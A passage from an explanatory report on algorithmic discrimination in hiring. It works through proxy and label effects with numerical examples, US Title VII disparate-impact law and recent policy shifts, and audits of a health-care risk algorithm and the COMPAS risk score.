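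In the sales example, 50 of the 100 applicants in each group would meet the target. The company interviews only graduates of well-known universities. In group A, 40 of the 50 applicants who would meet the target graduated from one, as did 10 of the other 50. In group B, 15 of the applicants who would meet the target did, as did 5 of the others. The company therefore interviews 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, a ratio of 0.40, although the groups are equally able.

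The company turns away 10 of the 50 able applicants in group A and 35 of the 50 in group B because they lack the degree. The degree still looks like a fair criterion because it is about equally reliable for everyone who holds it. Of the degree holders, 80% in group A and 75% in group B would meet the target.

The labels here are correct, the records are complete, and nobody involved is prejudiced against group B. Barocas describes this sort of discrimination as an artefact of statistical reasoning and calls it "unintentional redlining". Redlining is the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

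In this example, the company could fix the problem by collecting more detailed information. A short sales exercise would identify the 45 able people among the 130 without the degree. But the exercise costs money, while the university's name is already on the CV, and a company with plenty of applicants may see no reason to look further. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether the extra cost justifies assessing some groups less accurately than others.

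Outside hiring, it is less clear that disadvantaged people gain when companies know more about them. Barocas notes that detailed data can help lenders and employers find good prospects in populations they used to dismiss. It can also help a company identify individual customers who are not worth serving. A company that knows little about its customers may offer everybody the same service at the same price, so that people share the risk.

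### Deleting the group column

Many people's first thought is to remove race or sex from the data, but proxies can undo this.

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 60 of the 100 in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would stay a year. If the company's past records show the same rates, an algorithm given only each applicant's group would score everyone in group A at 0.60 and everyone in group B at 0.40. With a threshold of 0.50, the company would interview all of group A and none of group B.

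The company deletes the column and keeps postcodes. The city has two, north and south. Nine out of ten people in group A live in the north, and nine out of ten in group B live in the south. Within each group, people in the north are as likely to stay as people in the south.

| Postcode | From group A | From group B | Would stay | Share who would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 54 + 4 = 58 | 58% |
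| South | 10 | 90 | 6 + 36 = 42 | 42% |

The algorithm now scores northerners at 0.58 and southerners at 0.42, and the company interviews everyone from the north, which is 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. Deleting the column has raised the ratio only from 0 to 10/90, or 0.11.

The result is much worse than the perfect predictor's 0.67 because the threshold accepts nearly everyone in group A and rejects nearly everyone in group B, even though the groups' averages differ only modestly. The company turns away 6 of the 60 people in group A who would have stayed, and 36 of the 40 in group B.

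Barocas and Selbst call this redundant encoding. They take the idea from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which describes replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. This can happen without anyone noticing the equivalence. In the example, postcode improves the predictions only because it carries information about group membership, but an algorithm that minimises errors will still use it.

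Few features reveal as much as this postcode does, but weak clues can be combined. Grimmelmann imagines that birth year, car colour and favourite brand of potato chip might together reveal someone's national origin. If each of 25 features points to a person's correct group 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the 25 is right about 85% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller. Still, a company that checks its features one at a time and finds only faint links to race cannot conclude that the whole set is harmless.

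Feldman and colleagues proved how closely disparate selection is tied to how well people's group can be guessed from their remaining features. They measure the accuracy of such guesses by averaging the error rates for the two groups. An average of 0.50 is no better than chance, and guessing from the postcodes above gives 0.10. Suppose that a screener selects a share *a* of group A and a smaller share *b* of group B. Guessing that everyone it selects is from A and everyone it rejects is from B is wrong for 1 − *a* of group A and *b* of group B, so the average error is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2. If the screener falls at or below the four-fifths mark, *a* is at least 1.25 × *b*, and the average error is at most 0.50 − *b*/8.

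For the perfect predictor of staying, *a* is 0.60 and *b* is 0.40. The average error is 0.40, within the limit of 0.45. Any screener that breaks the four-fifths rule is therefore also a way of guessing people's group, though often a poor one. If nobody could guess group from the features with an average error within that limit, no screener using only those features could break the rule while selecting that share of group B. An outsider can run this check on the data without seeing the screener. However, failing to guess the group with one algorithm does not rule out a violation, since a better algorithm might succeed.

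The converse of the theorem also holds. If the features predict group membership well enough, somebody could build a screener that breaks the rule by selecting whoever looks like a member of group A. But an employer training a model for some other purpose won't necessarily end up with such a screener. A feature may reveal group membership and have no bearing on the target, in which case the algorithm is unlikely to rely on it. Only a test can show whether a real model relies on such a feature.

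Removing the postcode in the example would not deprive the company of any information it could legitimately want, because the postcode predicts who will stay only through its link to group membership. Commuting distance is harder to deal with, since a long commute gives people of every group a reason to quit. Evolv, which made software for employers with high staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of leaving. According to Barocas and Selbst, the firm knew that residential segregation could tie distance to race, and it left distance out, but other companies have used it.

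Evolv's choice shows that a firm can notice a proxy and decide not to use it, though Evolv's other measures may still have carried some of the same information. Barocas and Selbst concede there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must be linked to a protected group to be worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be to justify using it anyway. Better data would not settle either question, because both require judgements about fairness.

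Deleting the column can even make matters worse. If the call-centre company removes age from its records, the algorithm can no longer learn that different qualities predict success among older workers. The company also needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to calculate a selection-rate ratio. After the St George's case, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended that the application form start asking about race. *A Blot on the Profession* calls this ironic, but it was the only way to monitor whom the schools accepted.

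### Discriminating on purpose

An employer that wants to keep a group out could use any of these mechanisms deliberately. It could search its data for harmless-looking features that reveal who belongs to the group, or train a model on ratings it knows are unfair. Barocas and Selbst call this masking, because the model hides the intention to discriminate.

Outsiders would find intentional discrimination hard to prove. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes a bank that rejects one excellent applicant from the favoured group, then points to that rejection whenever anyone accuses it of bias. The person who intends to discriminate may also be someone other than the employer. Grimmelmann imagines a data broker that redlines a database of tenants, which is then used by software that screens job applicants. The resulting hiring decisions would in a real sense be racially motivated, but hardly anyone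 could work out why they were made.

Even so, Barocas and Selbst regard masking as the lesser worry. They argue that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive and complicated way of hiding it. They offer no data for this guess about motives. Building a model costs far less now than in 2015, which weakens the part of their argument about expense.

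### Why the authors call it emergent

Barocas and Selbst write that the discrimination is "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". An emergent property belongs to a whole but to none of its parts. In the postcode example, least squares treats every record alike, and the postcodes are correct. A manager set the threshold at 0.50 because both kinds of mistake cost the same. The city had divided its population between north and south long before the company opened. None of this was a decision to exclude group B, yet the company interviews one person from that group for every nine from the other. An investigator may therefore find no person or line of code responsible.

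Unintentional discrimination can still be foreseeable, because the company can calculate the ratio before it uses the model on anyone. If a manager sees a ratio of 0.11 and uses the model anyway, the result is no longer accidental. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that designers must consider the likely impact from the start.

"Almost always" is an empirical claim, which Barocas and Selbst support by reasoning about how people build models rather than by counting cases. St George's fits the claim imperfectly, because race was an explicit input to the program's scores. The logical part of their argument does not depend on this claim. It establishes that a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens.

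### How data mining can reduce discrimination

Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that abandoning data mining would be perverse when discrimination in employment is already so high. A formal procedure leaves managers less room for their own biases and can base decisions on better evidence than a recruiter's hunch. In the worked call-centre example, for instance, replacing supervisors' ratings with sales figures would raise the ratio under a perfect model from 0.60 to 1.0.

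Barocas and Selbst also report that some firms have used new kinds of public data to find skilled people whom employers traditionally overlook, and that these tools have made workforces more diverse, though they give no figures. Measuring such an effect requires comparing the model's decisions with those of the people it replaced, for the same applicants, and the records for that are often missing. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster, another London school. Nobody knew how many such applicants either school had, so these percentages don't show whether the program helped them.

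Barocas and Selbst expect employers' self-interest to reduce some of this discrimination. An employer that relies on university reputation misses 35 able people from group B, and it has a commercial reason to find them as long as the search costs less than they are worth. Bad labels and thin records also make employers miss able people. But the company that could predict perfectly who would stay has no such reason to change, because it misses nobody it wants. Its ratio is 0.67 because its predictions are right, and to change that ratio it would have to accept fewer employees who stay.

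## How American discrimination law treats a model nobody can explain

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is the main federal law that determines whether an employer has a legal reason to replace an accurate model that selects few people from one group.

A manager who builds a model to exclude a group commits disparate treatment, and the only difficulty is proving it. Most of the mechanisms of discrimination described in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* involve no such purpose, so Barocas and Selbst regard disparate impact as the best legal hope for the people harmed, though they expect it to fail many of those people. In their view, Title VII "would appear to bless" a model that predicts well, even if the patterns it has found reflect past prejudice.

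The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

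The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative.

### Tying the disparity to the model

In their testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst assume that the plaintiff gets past the first stage and expect the trouble to come later. A screening model makes part of this first stage easier. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that the skilled jobs went mostly to white people and the unskilled jobs mostly to others. The Supreme Court said they had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible. An applicant rejected by a program can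 name the program as that practice. The 1991 statute also lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, which should help a plaintiff facing an inscrutable model.

Getting the numbers is harder, because a rejected applicant knows only one result and needs the selection rates for whole groups. Courts also want a comparison with the qualified people in the relevant labour market, and the two sides can dispute who is qualified and how far that market extends. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, proposes that a disparity in the model's results on its training records should be enough to start a case, because the developers chose those records as representative of the people the model would judge. Kim would also accept evidence from real applicants, since a model that shows no disparity on its training records may show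 one in use.

### Why a model that predicts will usually pass

At the second stage, Barocas and Selbst would have a court ask whether the outcome the model predicts matters to the job. An employer that rejected somebody because an online advertisement hinted at an arrest record would have a poor defence if a criminal record had no bearing on the work, whether or not an algorithm was involved. An employer can therefore lose the case by choosing the wrong target variable.

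If the target is legitimate, the court asks whether the model predicts it well enough. Some courts require a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, while others ask whether the trait is "significantly correlated" with job performance. Neither standard requires a test to predict performance perfectly.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, describe three ways to validate a hiring test. An employer can show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist (content validity). It can show that the test measures a trait that matters to the work, such as honesty (construct validity). Or it can show with data that scores correlate with job performance (criterion-related validity). The usual standard for criterion-related validity is significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that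 chance alone would produce such a strong correlation less than one time in twenty.

An algorithm that searches thousands of facts for correlations with performance will almost certainly meet the third standard. With 10,000 employee records, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. Kim calls the test a tautology when an employer can satisfy it this way, because data mining works by finding correlations.

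Kim adds that the guidelines were written for tests like those in the early cases, which rested on psychological theories of ability. The guidelines borrowed psychologists' standards for checking such tests, but a data-mined model rests on no theory of behaviour. Some courts pay little attention to the guidelines and rely on common sense. Barocas and Selbst suspect that this could help plaintiffs, because many data-mined connections defy common sense.

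### Naming an alternative

If the model learned from prejudiced ratings or from too few older workers, the obvious alternative is the same model with the fault repaired, and an employer that refuses to repair it should lose at the third stage. Barocas and Selbst doubt that this will happen often, partly because the standard tests of validity miss prejudiced ratings. If a court sees that a model selects half as many people from one group as from another, but nobody can explain why, they find it hard to imagine the court ruling that the employer had refused an alternative that nobody could identify.

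A plaintiff who can't work out why a model disadvantages a group can sometimes still find another model that does the job with less harm. The argument treats these two tasks as one. With the training data, a plaintiff's expert could train a hundred models and compare their selection rates without knowing what caused the differences, and equally accurate models can have quite different rates. The expert would probably have to get the data from the employer through a court order.

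An employer that rents screening software from a vendor usually can't alter it. The employer can use the product as it is, hire experts or give up data analysis, and Barocas and Selbst think a plaintiff would struggle to describe this as a refusal to adopt something better.

### "Too good" and "not good enough"

Barocas and Selbst sort discriminatory models into two groups. The first group is models that are "not good enough", meaning that faulty labels, sparse records or coarse features make them less accurate than they could be. The law can address these models in principle, because fixing them helps both the employer and the disadvantaged group. The obstacles are practical difficulties in proving discrimination.

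A model is "too good" if it accurately predicts a trait that an employer may legitimately want but that some groups have more often than others. Better data won't narrow the resulting gap between the groups. The model counts as job-related, and a less harmful alternative will probably predict less accurately. The dispute is then about whether the trait matters enough to the job to justify the harm.

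The label "too good" fits the call-centre model, which predicted perfectly who would stay and had a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. It fits the postcode model badly, although Barocas and Selbst give proxies as their example of the "too good" group. The postcode model was right somewhat more often than chance, but it rejected 36 of the 40 people in group B who would have stayed, so calling it too accurate gives the employer too much credit.

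Barocas and Selbst say that courts would be certain to reject faulty models only if the law demanded that every hiring test be a true minimum requirement for the job. They say this standard would also nearly end data mining in employment.

### The New Haven firefighters

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) makes it risky for an employer to correct results after noticing a disparity. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written examinations for promotion. On the lieutenant's examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white.

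The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that discarding the results because of their racial pattern was itself disparate treatment. The city could have justified its decision with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, but the majority found no such basis because the examinations were job-related.

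If the call-centre company lowers the threshold for group B, it treats applicants differently because of their group. To justify that, it needs strong evidence that the unadjusted model is unlawful. But a court will probably accept a model that predicts well as job-related, so the company seldom has the evidence it needs to justify correcting it.

*Ricci* is a weaker obstacle to changes made earlier. The majority accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. When a developer compares two target variables before anybody applies, nobody has studied for a promotion and then lost it, as the firefighters in *Ricci* did. Kim also reads the case this way, and sees nothing in Title VII that stops employers from using data to find and reduce bias. The hard cases fall between these two situations, such as when a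 company discovers the disparity after using the model for a year and retrains it.

*Ricci* reflects an old disagreement about what discrimination law is for. On the anticlassification view, sorting people by race or sex is wrong, whoever gains from it. On the antisubordination view, practices that keep a disadvantaged group down are wrong, whether or not anybody sorts by group. Supporters of both views condemn an employer that refuses to hire Black applicants, but they disagree about a model with no race column and a ratio of 0.11. Supporters of anticlassification have little to object to until somebody corrects the scores by race, while supporters of antisubordination object to the model and welcome the correction.

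Barocas and Selbst think no technique will remove this conflict. They describe the underlying dispute as "really a discussion about what constitutes a tolerable level of disparate impact", and they find it hard to imagine that discussion taking place in American politics.

### Kim's reading of the statute

Kim thinks Title VII already forbids more than courts have recognised. One clause makes it unlawful to refuse to hire an individual because of race, sex or another listed trait. The next makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of such a trait. Kim argues that this second clause has its own meaning, though lawyers usually treat it as another name for disparate impact. An employer that ranks applicants by score is classifying them, and if the ranking deepens disadvantage by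 race or sex, Kim calls the result "classification bias".

The history of the text supports this somewhat. *Griggs* cited the second clause only in a footnote. In 1991 Congress put the three-stage test in a new subsection and left the clause as it was. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court remarked that the canneries' segregated dormitories and dining halls might be open to challenge under the second clause even if they had no disparate impact on hiring or promotion. Kim concedes that the remark is ambiguous.

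The clause forbids classifications that deprive people of opportunities "because of" their race. Kim's reading is weakest on this phrase, which opponents say requires an employer to have acted on race. Kim replies that it need not refer to motive. That reply is convincing for a postcode that is predictive only because it tracks group membership, but less so for commuting distance, which is itself relevant to the job.

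Kim would also change what each side has to prove. The employer would have to show that its data and its method of building the model had not skewed the results, because only the employer has the records. It would also have to show that the model measures something meaningful. The employer could not show this if nobody can interpret the model, and a correlation would not be enough.

Another of Kim's changes would favour employers. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates failed a state agency's written examination more often than white candidates, but the agency promoted so many of those who passed that 22.9% of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 13.5% of white candidates. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this "bottom line" was no defence, because the statute protects individuals and those who failed had lost their chance at the first step. Kim would allow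 the defence for algorithms, arguing that employers who are liable for every step have a reason not to examine any of them. Kim may well be right about incentives, but an able applicant rejected by a skewed model would have no remedy if the company hired enough other people from the same group.

### A score that carries only group membership

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, reply to Barocas and Selbst with an imaginary court opinion about a police department staffed by animals. The department deleted each officer's species from its personnel files, trained a model on them to predict an index of job performance, and now hires applicants who score 120 or more. The mix of species among new officers used to match that of the applicants, but now almost all new officers are carnivores. The opinion treats it as settled that the records are accurate and sufficient,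 that the index is a fair measure and that nobody intended any harm, so the only remaining problem is that other information in the files may serve as a proxy for species.

Four officers represent the whole set of records.

| Officer | Group | Job performance | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

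The model seems to work. The two officers who scored 100 average 100 in performance, and the two who scored 150 average 150, so each extra point of score goes with an extra point of performance on average. The correlation between score and performance is about 0.45. With twenty officers, five like each of these four, that correlation would be statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

But both herbivores score 100 and both carnivores score 150, so the score gives no information beyond an officer's species. It doesn't distinguish Amy from Charles, although their performance differs by 100 points. With a threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and turn away Charles, who is the better officer. If the department could select on performance itself, the same threshold would admit Charles and Denise, one from each group.

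The model has in effect filled in the deleted species column and assigned everybody the average for their group. An employer that did this openly would be breaking the law, even if the averages really differed. Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that doing it in two steps is no better and amounts to disparate treatment, even if the employer does not know that its model works this way.

Grimmelmann and Westreich would therefore change the second stage. Once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer would have to show that its model predicts job performance and explain why. The imaginary department's model gives extra points to applicants with a certain favourite song. The department would have a legitimate reason for the points if it could produce evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more and that fitter officers catch more criminals. Otherwise, it would lose. Like Kim,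 they put this burden on the employer. A department could keep its trade secrets, but it could not then rely on the model's accuracy in its defence.

The rule has a precedent in lending. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in guidance on credit scoring that it would treat a variable as justified if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and also had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

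The four-officer table is invented, but it proves that a score can correlate significantly with job performance and still provide no information about individuals. Criterion-related validity alone therefore can't rule this out. Only tests on real hiring models could show how many come close to this.

An employer can also test a model without explaining it, by comparing scores with performance *within* each group. In the table, the score is constant within each group, so the model fails. The employer could run this test on any model if it had recorded group membership.

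Passing the test would not settle much. Suppose the model gave Amy 90, Charles 110, Bert 140 and Denise 160. It would rank the officers correctly within each group but still reject Charles and hire Bert. Most of the spread in the scores would still come from species. In a mixed case like this, the court needs to know what the model is picking up, and the demand for an explanation is more compelling than in the paper's own example. But an employer may respond with a story that is merely plausible, which is why the opinion's request for empirical evidence about the music matters so much.

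### The Justice Department's reading

Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact claims. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected to the agency's enforcement plan, citing the growing use of AI in employment decisions and its "inherent biases" (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

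In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that it was not.

The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal outcomes. It says nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer will discriminate by race, adjusting its decisions to keep its racial totals level. Its main example is New Haven's decision to discard its examinations. The office concludes that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate in this way, because it could not order them to.

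The opinion draws on two 2026 Supreme Court rulings about electoral districts, not employment. It quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, an unsigned ruling of 2 June, to describe the problem as a tension between disparate-impact claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The office replaced some of the Court's words in the quotation with "disparate-impact" and "Title VII", which appear in square brackets. The opinion also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* for the principle that government may not force others to discriminate by race.

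The office would keep disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intentions, and does not say that every form of it is unconstitutional. It would impose liability only where a practice reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". On that reading, most of the discrimination Barocas and Selbst describe would no longer be unlawful, because they argue that nobody intends it.

The office also makes each stage harder for a plaintiff. Plaintiffs would have to show from the outset that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. An employer whose model counts commuting distance could then blame the disparity on the city's segregated housing. At the second stage, a practice would need only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that it was job-related. A plaintiff could still argue that scoring people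 by their web browser is arbitrary, but a record of successful predictions would probably make the practice "helpful". At the third stage, the plaintiff would need particular evidence that an equally effective alternative is available.

Parts of this fit the statute poorly. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court left plaintiffs with the burden of persuasion on business necessity. Congress overrode that in 1991 and required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related. A presumption in the employer's favour returns much of that burden to plaintiffs. The office answers that Title VII never defines "job related" or "business necessity", and that when a statute can be read two ways, courts should prefer the reading that avoids a constitutional problem.

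The phrase "equally effective" is also disputed. When the office quotes the statute on alternatives, it adds those words in square brackets. Kim reads the 1991 law as rejecting the requirement in *Wards Cove* that alternatives be equally effective, costs included, but says Congress left the exact standard unsettled. If a fairer software model predicts slightly less well or costs slightly more, the plaintiff's case may depend on whether alternatives must be equally effective.

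The Uniform Guidelines have drawn criticism from opposite sides. Grimmelmann and Westreich reject them because they accept a bare correlation, and Kim thinks they are irrelevant to data mining. The Office of Legal Counsel considers their validation rules unlawful because they require too much. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Office's opinion calls the validation process "incomprehensible" and far beyond anything Title VII requires.

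### What binds an employer now

The three-stage test is still in the statute, and only Congress can repeal it. The executive order and the June opinion direct federal agencies but do not change the statute, and neither would the EEOC's planned withdrawal of its guidelines. Crowell & Moring advise employers that they can still face liability because the opinion lacks the force of law, and that defendants will probably use its arguments in court. For now, the main effect of these measures is that an applicant with a disparate-impact claim can expect little help from the federal government. That is a serious loss when the evidence is on a company's servers, since an individual plaintiff can seldom afford to examine a model.

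In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded the disparate-impact provisions of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. It could do so because Congress never wrote disparate impact into the statute itself. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, to state that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

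Many states take the opposite view. In their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states said that disparate impact remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite an act of Congress. They want to keep it because it removes barriers that serve no real need and catches deliberate discrimination that people have disguised well. The guidance creates no new duties, but these officials can bring cases under their own states' laws, whatever the EEOC decides. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine on similar grounds, arguing that it protects qualified workers of all backgrounds and that hiring algorithms, as has always been true of paper tests, must measure what the job requires.

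Courts have begun to consider who is liable for discrimination caused by software that employers buy. Kim had thought it highly uncertain whether Title VII's provision on employment agencies covered software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that Workday was not an employment agency on the facts alleged, but that it could be liable as the agent of employers that had handed screening over to it. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

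Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The agency theory would still ease one of the difficulties Barocas and Selbst described. An employer may be unable to repair a program it rents, but the vendor can, so a plaintiff who sues the vendor has a defendant that can adopt an alternative.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about how far an employer can go in seeking such an alternative. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a dispute over four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A group of parents say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide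 whether a group claiming that a neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm in order to prove intentional discrimination.

The case does not arise under Title VII, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that it could affect employment law. An employer might have two equally accurate models and pick the one with the higher selection-rate ratio. The third stage of Title VII's disparate-impact test encourages this choice, since an employer that refuses a less harmful alternative can be liable. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the parents win, applicants whom the other model would have selected may find it easier to sue.

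## Audits of systems used on real people

Researchers and journalists have audited several decision systems without going to court, and what they learned depended heavily on the information they could obtain. A team studying an American health-care algorithm had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, while reporters studying a criminal risk score had only the scores and records of later arrests. Amsterdam built a welfare-fraud model that people could read, tested it for bias before using it, and let reporters check the results.

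### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

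The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers also knew that the target variable was the future cost of each patient's care, not illness.

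Black patients effectively had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

The score predicted cost fairly for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes, but they could not separate these with their data. A model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, whatever the reasons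 for the difference. The choice of target variable had this effect in a system that hospitals were using, as Barocas and Selbst had warned it could.

Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients qualified automatically, against 2.8% of White patients. An auditor who compared only these rates would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. The researchers could see that it should have selected many more Black patients only because they had blood tests and diagnoses to compare with the scores.

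### Swapping patients and changing the label

In the study's best-known result, a simulated correction of the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next pair were equally ill. The result shows how large the disparity was, but it does not predict what a better algorithm would do. The researchers used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and they never added White patients from below the cut-off, however sick they were.

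In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a change that a developer could make. They trained three new models in the same way and without race, changing only the label, and tested them on a third of the data that they had held back. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted only avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

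Changing the label reduced accuracy modestly. Patients in the cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those in the top 3% of the chronic conditions model. Because only the label changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version, so the result shows that the fault could be repaired, but not that any patient benefited.

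Doctors' judgement had done little to correct the scores. Among the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

### Error rates in a criminal risk score

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based tool, sold by Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined how it had worked in Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used it to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They selected the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched court and jail records for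 later arrests.

The reporters matched people by name and date of birth and found mistakes in just under 4% of a sample of 400 cases. They treated scores of 5 and above as predictions of reoffending and compared them with new arrests over two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
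| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low-risk.

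Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company argued that its ratings had predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating is equally likely to be right whichever group the defendant belongs to. The last row of the table largely supports this, though higher-risk ratings were right slightly more often for Black defendants.

ProPublica's data also included too many people with new arrests because of an error in how the reporters processed the two-year records, which Barenstein (2019) identified in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*. This inflates the arrest rates in the table and the share of ratings that proved right. It should have much less effect on the two error rates, because each compares only people with the same outcome.

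### How both sides could be right

Suppose a risk tool rates people either high or low. In every group, 60% of people rated high and 20% of people rated low are arrested again. Two groups of 100 people differ only in how many members get each rating.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 75 (45 arrested again, 30 not) | 25 (15 arrested again, 10 not) |
| Rated low | 25 (5 arrested again, 20 not) | 75 (15 arrested again, 60 not) |
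| All arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

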